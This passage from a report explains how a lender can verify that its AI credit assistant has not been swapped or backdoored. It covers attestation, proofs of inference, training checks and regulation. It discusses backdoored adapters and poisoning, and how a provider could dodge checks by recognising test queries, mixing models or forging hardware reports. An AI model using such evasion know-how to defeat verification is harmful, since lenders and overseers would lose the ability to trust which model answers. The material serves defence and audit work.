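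When Hoque and colleagues added backdoors by retraining whole classifiers on data that was 10% poisoned, the labels changed for 79% of SDBF's images, compared with 6% of ordinary images. An owner could therefore notice the side effects of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. However, adding a backdoor with a small adapter instead of retraining the whole model might have much weaker side effects.

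These percentages can't be assumed to hold for a credit assistant, because Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They mention two similar methods for language models but did not evaluate them. Neither of the papers by Chauvin and colleagues measured how easily a provider could recognise their queries. The proof doesn't depend on images, so it should also apply to border inputs, which are useful because they are more sensitive than ordinary prompts. One-letter messages also look very different from loan applications, which could make them easy to recognise.

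If the lender suspects its provider, it is safer to query the model with realistic applications. Both the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues and the simple comparison of recommendations can use them, although both need more computing than a one-token query. A provider can still make the difference harder to detect by mixing two models at random. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware evidence as a stronger alternative, provided the company hosting the model agrees to supply it.

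### Ownership fingerprints

Researchers often call sensitive test queries "fingerprints", but they also use the word for a method with the opposite purpose. An ownership fingerprint helps a developer show that someone else's service runs a copy of its model. The developer wants the fingerprint to survive fine-tuning or quantisation, since a copier may do either, whereas a lender checking for tampering wants such changes to alter the answers to its test queries.

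*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SimPrint, which hides an owner's signature in a model's answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. Before releasing the model, the developer edits its weights so that about half of the answers differ from the original model's. A secret key turns the answers into bits, which an error-correcting code groups into 24 blocks of eight. The code can recover the signature as long as 2e + r is at most 16, where e is the number of wrong blocks and r is the number of unreadable ones. It can therefore tolerate eight wrong blocks if the rest are readable.

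Hong and colleagues recovered the signature every time from three models, including after further fine-tuning, pruning, 4-bit quantisation and merging with another model. If the credit assistant's base model had such a fingerprint, the developer could help the lender confirm where the assistant came from, even through an API. But the contractor's backdoored adapter would probably leave the fingerprint intact, so the tampered assistant would pass the check.

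## Proving which model is running

Verified files and a correct AI-BOM don't show which model the hosting company's server is running. Audits have the same gap. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how a dishonest provider can deploy a different model after an auditor has correctly certified one, without users noticing. Statistical tests of the API may catch the change, but a provider that recognises the test queries can use the approved model to answer them.

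The lender can ask for two stronger kinds of evidence. In remote attestation, the server's hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. In a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider shows mathematically that particular weights produced an answer. Attestation adds little overhead to running a model, but the lender has to trust the hardware. A proof removes the need for that trust but takes dozens of times as much computing as the answer itself.

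### How a server attests to its model

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area whose memory even the server's owner can't read or alter. Recent Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer), and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips extend the protection to graphics processors. Cai and colleagues combined the two to build an API for a Llama model. For the credit assistant, a similar design with a fresh challenge, a standard part of remote attestation, would work like this:

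1. The hosting company starts a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. A small program covered by those hashes then checks the rest of the disk, including the serving software.
2. The virtual machine opens an encrypted channel to the graphics processor, so that the hosting company can't alter data on the way.
3. The serving software hashes the model's files and refuses to start if they differ from the approved ones.
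4. The serving software creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
5. The lender sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the start-up hashes and a hash of the public key.
6. The lender checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, the challenge against the number it sent, and the hashes against the approved values. Only then does it send an application, encrypted so that nobody without the private key can read it.

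Without the challenge, the hosting company could replay a report from last month, when the right software was running. The public key prevents the company from using one machine with the right software to produce reports while another machine answers requests. The second machine lacks the private key, so it can't take part in the encrypted connection.

That connection has to end inside the protected machine. Many services decrypt traffic earlier, at a load balancer that distributes requests among servers, and whoever controls the load balancer could change "decline" to "approve" while the report remained valid. The lender could also have the serving software sign each answer together with a hash of the loan application. An auditor could then check months later which attested machine produced a given recommendation.

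### What the report has to cover

Anything missing from the hashes remains open to change:

| Left out | What the hosting company could still do |
|---|---|
| Base weights | Serve a smaller or more heavily quantised model |
| Adapter | Load a tampered adapter on the approved base |
| System prompt and chat template | Relax the 40% debt limit |
| Generation settings | Make the recommendations more random |
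| Serving software | Send applications to another model, or edit the answers |

The serving software matters most, because it hashes the other parts. Cai and colleagues say it needs to be open source so that customers can inspect it and calculate the expected hash. The vendor can keep the model's weights private. The lender then can't calculate their hash, but it can check that the same model name always comes with the same hash. That would tell the lender that the model hasn't changed since validation, though not what the model contains.

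A hash taken at start-up can go out of date because some serving programs can load a new adapter while they run. The approved software must either disable this feature or check each adapter against the approved hash before loading it. Even a routine security patch to the operating system changes the start-up hashes, so the assistant will stop working unless the lender has calculated and approved the new values beforehand.

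The protection doesn't slow a busy server much. Cai and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The protection cut throughput from 117 to 99 tokens a second (15%) with one request at a time, and from 971 to 943 (3%) with 64 simultaneous requests. A model spread across several processors might lose more, since more data would cross encrypted channels.

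The lender still has to trust that the manufacturers designed the protection correctly and kept their signing keys secret. It also needs the right expected values, calculated from unaltered serving software. Attestation depends on physical security too. Research since 2025 has shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections on some current processors with fairly cheap equipment and forge reports. The hosting company has that access because it keeps the servers in its own building, so attestation is better evidence against a remote intruder or a careless engineer than against a hosting company determined to cheat.

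### Evidence about the training run

Hardware can also provide evidence of how a model was made. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, worked with Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, on AICert, a prototype that links an AI-BOM to a fine-tuning run. Nobody can check an ordinary AI-BOM by repeating the training, because two runs with the same code and data can produce different weights, so AICert records the run as it happens.

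AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. Software can change the chip's registers only by extending them, which replaces the old value R with H(R, m), where H is a hash function and m is the new measurement. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. AICert measures the firmware and operating system as the machine starts, then adds measurements of the training procedure, the data and the resulting weights. The chip signs the result. In *AIBoMGen*, by contrast, the platform's operator vouches for the record.

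AICert showed that a certificate of this kind can cover fine-tuning on graphics processors, and its makers released the code. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that it worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data publicly available online, which rules out a lender's loan files. They add that no third party had audited it and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. They also say someone could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but they list detecting poisoned data as an unsolved problem.

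If the training provider offers no attestation, a customer can look for traces of its own data in the finished model. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) does this with a harmless backdoor. Before handing over the training data, the customer adds examples, usually about 0.5% of the total, whose prompts end with a trigger phrase and whose answers begin with a signature phrase. After training, the customer sends the model about ten prompts containing the trigger and looks for the signature in its answers.

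Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on seven datasets. The signature appeared for more than 90% of triggered prompts in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. The lowest rate was 36%, for Llama on summaries of Japanese news. Two OpenAI models that they could access only through an API produced the signature every time, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

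The reported p-values, around 10⁻⁴⁰ for most datasets, overstate the evidence. The calculation treats each match as a separate lucky guess, but all the added examples share one signature, so a provider that guessed it once would pass every check. The p-value for the cooking-recipe dataset implies that the chance of guessing that signature is about one in 16 billion, which is still small enough to rule out luck.

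Passing the test is weaker evidence of how much training the provider did. Zhang and colleagues found that five marked examples were enough for Gemma to learn the signature. If 50 of 10,000 examples were marked, a provider that trained on a random tenth of the data would include at least five marked examples about 57% of the time, and could well pass. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, saying that the method catches only a provider that skips fine-tuning altogether. A contractor could also train on all of the lender's data, pass the test and add a backdoor of his own.

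Jin and colleagues propose a successor, AFTUNE, that replaces the hidden phrase with spot checks. It divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The provider saves the model's internal state at the edges of each block and sends the customer the hashes. The customer then picks blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes them and compares the results with the saved ones, without the weights leaving the provider. Because the provider has already sent the hashes, it can't repair a block after learning that the customer chose it.

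The chance of detecting tampering depends on how many blocks the provider altered. If it altered 100 of 1,000, checking ten at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it altered only one, the chance is 1%. Customers can improve their chances by choosing which blocks to check. To find poisoned data, Jin and colleagues recommend verifying the input block at every training step, which would show whether the provider trained on the agreed examples and no others.

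On Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, AFTUNE lengthened training by 11% to 36%. It stored 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, and checking one block took 21 seconds to two minutes. AFTUNE can also check individual answers, but bfloat16 rounding errors were large enough to hide an attacker's changes, so Jin and colleagues had to use 32-bit arithmetic instead.

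### Proving an answer from the weights

AFTUNE still depends on an enclave, whereas a zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. Such a proof lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights W, as in the proofs about drift from a base model. For each prompt x and answer y, the provider then proves that y = F(W, x, r), where F is the model's calculation and r is the random seed used to pick tokens. The lender checks the proof against the commitment.

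Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many systems check these sums with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the provider has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that they add to 10. These four numbers are the values of f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y at the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

1. The provider sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4 + 2x. The lender checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
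2. The lender picks a random x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 14. The provider sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y, and the lender checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
3. The lender picks a random y, say 3, and calculates h(3) = 2. The provider uses its commitment to show that f(5, 3) really is 2.

A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false g. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a check at a random x would almost certainly expose it. Real systems choose x from a very large range, about 2¹²⁴ numbers in one recent design. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. For functions that aren't sums, the provider proves that each input and output pair appears in an agreed lookup table.

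Producing such a proof takes a lot of computation because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation and uses exact integers, which AI chips handle poorly (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). According to the same survey, zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an answer from the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on ordinary processors. Polyhedra (2025), which makes proof software, claimed about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core.

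Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) processed 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Anthropic tested its prototype, FlashProve, on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Anthropic said an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

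Even so, the gap between proofs and attested hardware remains large:

| Evidence | Model tested | Computing time compared with an unprotected answer | What the lender checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested H100 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1.03 to 1.18 times | A signature and a few hashes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 41 to 50 times | A 141 MB proof, in 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 72 to 94 times | A 19 MB proof, in 17 seconds |

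*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter design, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values in a few milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Verification takes 12 milliseconds, but each proof covers only a small part of the calculation and exposes some of the weights to the client.

Proofs of training take longer to generate than proofs of single answers. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, which Xia and colleagues put at about a thousand times the length of the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, proving the training of a 500-step adapter would take about 35 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step and ties the proof to a committed dataset, but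 Xia and colleagues found no model size reported, so the speed is hard to interpret. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the provider proves only how well the finished model scores on inputs that an auditor chooses, instead of proving every training step. This took 131 seconds for 512 tokens on the largest model, which has 13 billion weights.

### What the new proofs cover

A proof needs an exact calculation, but the usual floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results from run to run. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove an integer version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two related Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general-knowledge and maths tests. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that none of 192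 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. The lender would therefore have to validate and approve the integer version, and the hosting company would have to serve it.

FlashProve is a poor fit for the credit assistant because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and a loan application might have far more. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof also checks only one token by default. That might be enough for the word "approve", but it would leave the written summary unproven. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove the protocol's main security properties, but doesn't promise that the running code matches the protocol.

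Sable can handle up to 16,384 tokens and covers the whole reply. However, it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that someone could recover secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, which would take six days at 100,000 applications a month. This would matter to a contractor who keeps the weights secret, but not if the lender already has them. FlashProve hides the weights, and one 39-minute set-up covers about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a version for commercial APIs without that limit, but it needs about 32 bytes of stored data per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

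Neither a proof nor an attestation report would reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved adapter.

For a lender, cost may be a smaller obstacle than the overhead suggests. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving all 100,000 applications would cost about $8,000 a month and occupy four or five graphics processors, although the proofs would take up at least 14 terabytes of storage.

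The lender could also ask for proofs of a random 1% of applications after it has received the answers. If a substituted model had changed 300 recommendations that month, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, for which the hosting company couldn't produce a valid proof. If only 50 had changed, the chance would be about 40%. The hosting company can't treat the checked applications differently, as it could with test queries, because it answers every application before it learns which ones the lender will check.

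## Change approval and the rules for financial models

A valid proof or attestation report can show that a model with a particular hash is answering the lender's requests, but not that anyone authorised that model. If the lender's records contain only "credit assistant 1.4, approved in June", nobody can check a changed hash against the approval, because the records don't identify which files, prompt or settings were approved.

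### The approval record

An approval record links one exact version of a model to the tests it passed and the person who accepted the results. For the credit assistant it might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The hash of the lender's signed manifest, which covers the base, adapter 1.4, tokenizer, configuration, system prompt and serving software |
| Permitted use | Recommendations on personal loans, with an underwriter making each decision |
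| Validation results | Answers to 3,000 fixed applications, approval rates by group, and the outcome of the search for backdoors |
| Changes allowed without revalidation | Security patches to the operating system, and extra servers of the same type |
| Changes that require revalidation | New weights, a new adapter, any edit to the prompt or chat template, a different numerical precision or type of processor |
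| Other reasons to revalidate | An unexplained monitoring alarm, a new lending rule, or a marked shift in who applies |
| Approval | The approver's name, the date, and when the approval expires |
| Fallback | The hash of the last approved version and the location of a protected copy |

An AI-BOM can supply much of the first entry, but it is meant to describe components, not to record who at the lender accepted them and on what conditions.

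The list of allowed changes needs the most care. Without it, every security patch makes the assistant unauthorised, and staff soon learn to ignore the process. But a vague entry such as "minor updates" lets whoever makes a change decide whether it qualifies. Anthropic's instruction to make its models less wordy probably looked minor too. An allowed change may still produce a new hash, so someone has to add that hash to the record before the change goes live, even if nobody repeats the validation tests.

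People who can deploy a model should not be able to edit its approval record, since an intruder with both permissions could make the record match a tampered file. The lender should also keep old records, including those for versions it rejected, and log which server and model version produced each recommendation.

A substitute model is unauthorised even if it performs well. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that a US bank regulator takes a similar view, suggesting that activity outside an AI system's approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the output looks reasonable.

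### US guidance after SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the main US guidance on model risk until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2 also supersedes a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

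The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, describes sound practice in general terms. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, and when and how thoroughly they validate it again depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. In an emergency, a bank may use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance also covers model inventories, adequate documentation and validation of vendors' models, but it doesn't mention hashes or bills of materials.

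The guidance also does not cover the credit assistant. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) because they are new and changing quickly. A conventional credit score or card-fraud model is still covered. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it.

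Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said in the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) that the exclusion would help banks to keep innovating. But American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap seven months later with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduced a framework for the agency's examiners. The title reflects a recent executive order, and the OCC (2026) explains in the framework that "super intelligence" covers what the government previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, including those used for credit decisions and fraud detection.

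Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's suggestions for handling changes, which are not enforceable requirements. A bank may document a system's purpose, data access and permitted actions before deployment and again after a material change. It may also link these limits to an inventory that records the system's provenance, and extend its security controls to the integrity of the model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights a point in the framework that is directly relevant to tampering: validation at a single point in time may be insufficient if a vendor's updates or new prompts can alter a system's behaviour.

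The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative risk tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting is in the next, "high". The credit assistant would be in the "high" tier as long as its underwriters make the decisions themselves. If they accept nearly every recommendation, an examiner might reasonably treat it as "critical".

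### Rules in other jurisdictions

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with those that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud, so the lender's card-fraud model would avoid the duties for high-risk systems. The credit assistant would still have them, even though an underwriter makes the decision, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

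The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. From then on, providers must build systems that log events automatically, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. The Act lists model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components, among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. Providers can choose the method. Hashing the model's files would be a sensible part of compliance, but the Act doesn't require it.

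A provider must also repeat its conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A lender that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own name counts as the provider, so its list of planned changes could determine whether it needs a new assessment.

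Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and many other financial firms to record, test, approve and verify changes to their IT systems. It has no exception for fraud models. Rules under DORA also require firms to track the third-party software libraries behind their critical services. That comes closest to requiring a bill of materials, but it covers software, not model weights or adapters.

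In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The regulator expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them independently and check that each one runs as intended. The statement's definition of a model includes models with qualitative output, so it can cover a system that writes text.

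In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover generative AI and provide for an inventory and controls on changes. Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models at banks and insurers, including vendor models. According to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 For Model Risk Management And AI Use*, a model's risk rating will determine how closely a firm reviews it and how senior its approver must be.

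| Rule | Legal position in late 2026 | Does it cover the credit assistant? | Main demand when a model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Current, not enforceable | No | Validation suited to the change |
| OCC examiner framework | Current, not enforceable | Yes, at national banks | Suggested documentation after a material change |
| EU AI Act | Credit duties start in December 2027 | Yes | A new assessment after a substantial modification |
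| DORA | In force | Yes | Recorded, tested and approved changes |
| UK SS1/23 | Current supervisory expectations | Yes, at the banks it covers | Independent validation |
| Singapore guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | Yes | Controls on changes |
| Canada's E-23 | Starts in May 2027 | Yes | Review and approval according to risk |

These rules call for documented control, but none specifically requires a hash of the model's files or an AI-BOM. A lender could have a complete inventory and properly signed approvals while one of its servers runs a different adapter from the approved one.

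### Breaking the law without knowing it

A lender in this position is still responsible for what the assistant does. The OCC's framework states that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. Steptoe warns that errors or unauthorised actions by an AI system may breach existing rules on fair lending and disclosure.

In the US, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and these must be the reasons that actually led to it. Suppose someone alters the adapter so that it recommends refusing people from certain postcodes, but writes in its summaries that their debts are too high for their income. The underwriter agrees and copies this false reason into the refusal letter, believing it to be true. The applicant pays off a car loan, applies again and is refused again. The OCC's risk tiers take into account whether a bank can trace an output to reasons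 good enough for these letters. This is difficult with a language model even when nobody has tampered with it, because the explanation it writes may not reflect how it reached its recommendation.

US law also forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender using an altered adapter that sets a stricter debt limit for women would break this law even if the overall approval rate barely changed. If the adapter instead used something that tends to differ between groups, such as postcode, whether this was legal would depend on the country and the facts.

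Extra approvals can be unlawful as well. EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 allow a loan only if the creditworthiness assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. The contractor's customers get their loans because the assessment is wrong.

A tampered model can stop a bank from reporting suspicious transactions. US banks generally have 30 days to file a report after first detecting facts that could justify it. If the model closes ten alerts about one customer, no investigator sees those facts. The duty to report also covers activity that a bank has reason to suspect, so even if the bank argued that it had detected nothing, its regulator would ask why its controls failed. Under sanctions law, which is stricter, a US bank can face a civil penalty for a prohibited payment even if it didn't know the payment was prohibited.

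Following SR 26-2 would not protect a bank from any of this. According to another footnote in the guidance, regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

### One update to the credit assistant

On 1 September the contractor tells the lender that he has retrained the adapter on this year's applications. He delivers version 1.5 with a signed manifest, an updated AI-BOM and a description of the change. The lender's engineers verify the signature, confirm that the base is still release 2.1, and open an approval record containing the new hashes. The production servers continue to run version 1.4.

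The validation team then runs version 1.5 on its fixed set of 3,000 applications. The contractor has never seen them, because he could otherwise train the adapter to do well on them. Version 1.4 approved 1,800 of the 3,000, or 60%, and version 1.5 approves 1,812.

The total number of approvals has barely changed, but 66 individual recommendations have. Version 1.5 approves 39 applicants whom 1.4 refused, and refuses 27 whom 1.4 approved. The 1% rate of chance disagreement assumed earlier would produce about 30 changes. The team reads all 66 and finds that nine of the 27 new refusals come from a group with only 150 applications in the set. That group's approval rate has dropped from 60% to 54%, while everyone else's has risen slightly.

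The contractor had removed loan files with foreign payslips from the training data because they were hard to read, unintentionally removing many of the group's successful applications too. The lender rejects 1.5 but keeps its record. On 21 September the contractor delivers 1.6, trained with those files restored. It changes 34 recommendations, with no noticeable effect on any group. The team also searches the new adapter for backdoors. The head of validation signs the approval on 28 September, and engineers install 1.6 on one of the lender's ten servers, then on the other nine a few days later.

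On 19 October a weekly audit of the files on the servers finds that the adapter on the seventh server doesn't match version 1.6. Its hash is on file as that of the rejected version 1.5. An engineer had restarted the server with an old script and turned off the start-up check to save time.

The lender takes the server out of service, copies its files and logs as evidence, and reinstalls 1.6 from a read-only copy. If every server had been affected, or if the lender had doubted 1.6 itself, it would have confirmed that the approval for 1.4 was still valid and gone back to that version. An accident is the most likely explanation, but someone should still check who could have edited the script. A hash that matched no record would have been more alarming, and the lender would also have had to replace passwords and examine the registry.

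The lender then reviews past decisions. The seventh server passed its previous audit on 12 October, so it could have run the wrong adapter for up to seven days. At 100,000 applications a month, one server in ten handles about 2,300 in a week. Rerunning them all through version 1.6 costs about $35 at the $3 per million tokens assumed earlier. Without a log of which server answered which application, the lender would have to rerun all 23,000 from that week, for about $350. That would still be cheap, but underwriters would have to read about 230 disagreements caused by chance alone, instead of about 23.

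Underwriters reassess every application on which the two versions disagree, without seeing either recommendation. They also need to compare the reasons given for refusals that both versions recommend, since the letter for a correct refusal can still give the wrong reasons. Applicants who should have been approved get a new decision, and others may need a corrected letter. Legal 500 describes similar steps in the OCC's framework, in which a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the work is complete.

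US banks must also notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted their business or is likely to. One server with a rejected adapter would probably not qualify, but an intruder who could change all ten servers might.

### When the vendor keeps the weights

If the lender had bought the credit assistant as an online service, it would have had no adapter to hash in September and no server to audit in October. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still regards validation and monitoring as sound practice. The OCC takes a similar view of generative AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that outsourcing doesn't generally relieve a bank of accountability for the risks. The lender would therefore have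 had to use its contract to obtain the information and access it couldn't get from the files.

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends contract terms on material changes, subcontracted AI providers, incident reports, audit rights and liability. A lender worried about altered models could turn these into more specific requirements:

- **Notice.** The vendor announces every change to the weights, adapters, prompts, numerical precision and serving software, say 30 days ahead.
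- **Fixed versions.** A version name always refers to the same files and settings, and the old version stays available until the lender has approved the new one.
- **Testing.** The lender can run its fixed applications on the new version first, and the vendor may not train on them.
- **Evidence.** The vendor supplies a hash of the weights for each version, attestation reports from its servers and, if possible, log-probabilities.
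- **Incidents.** The vendor warns the lender promptly of any tampering, keeps its logs and helps to identify affected decisions.
- **Exit.** The lender can leave without penalty if the vendor changes the model without notice.

The parties will probably argue most about the word "material". A vendor that has to report only material changes may decide that a move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights is routine. Mayer Brown suggests that when AI systems act outside their authority, the vendor should report every case but owe compensation only for material ones. The same compromise would work for model changes. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the 30-day wait. The vendor could report them within a day, and the lender could then rerun its fixed set of applications.

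Many software vendors build on another company's model, so the lender may depend on a firm with which it has no contract. Composer 2's customers depended on Kimi K2.5 in this way. The lender's contract with its vendor should name these companies and require notice when one of them changes its model.

Without attestation, the vendor could repeat last year's hash indefinitely. An independent laboratory could also hold a copy of each version under a confidentiality agreement, calculate its hash and search it for backdoors, so the lender would not need to see the weights.

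A large vendor may refuse most of these terms to a small lender, which would then depend mainly on querying the API. In that case, it would be safer to give the service less influence, for example by having it extract figures from payslips for an underwriter to check, and to use a model whose files the lender holds for the recommendation.
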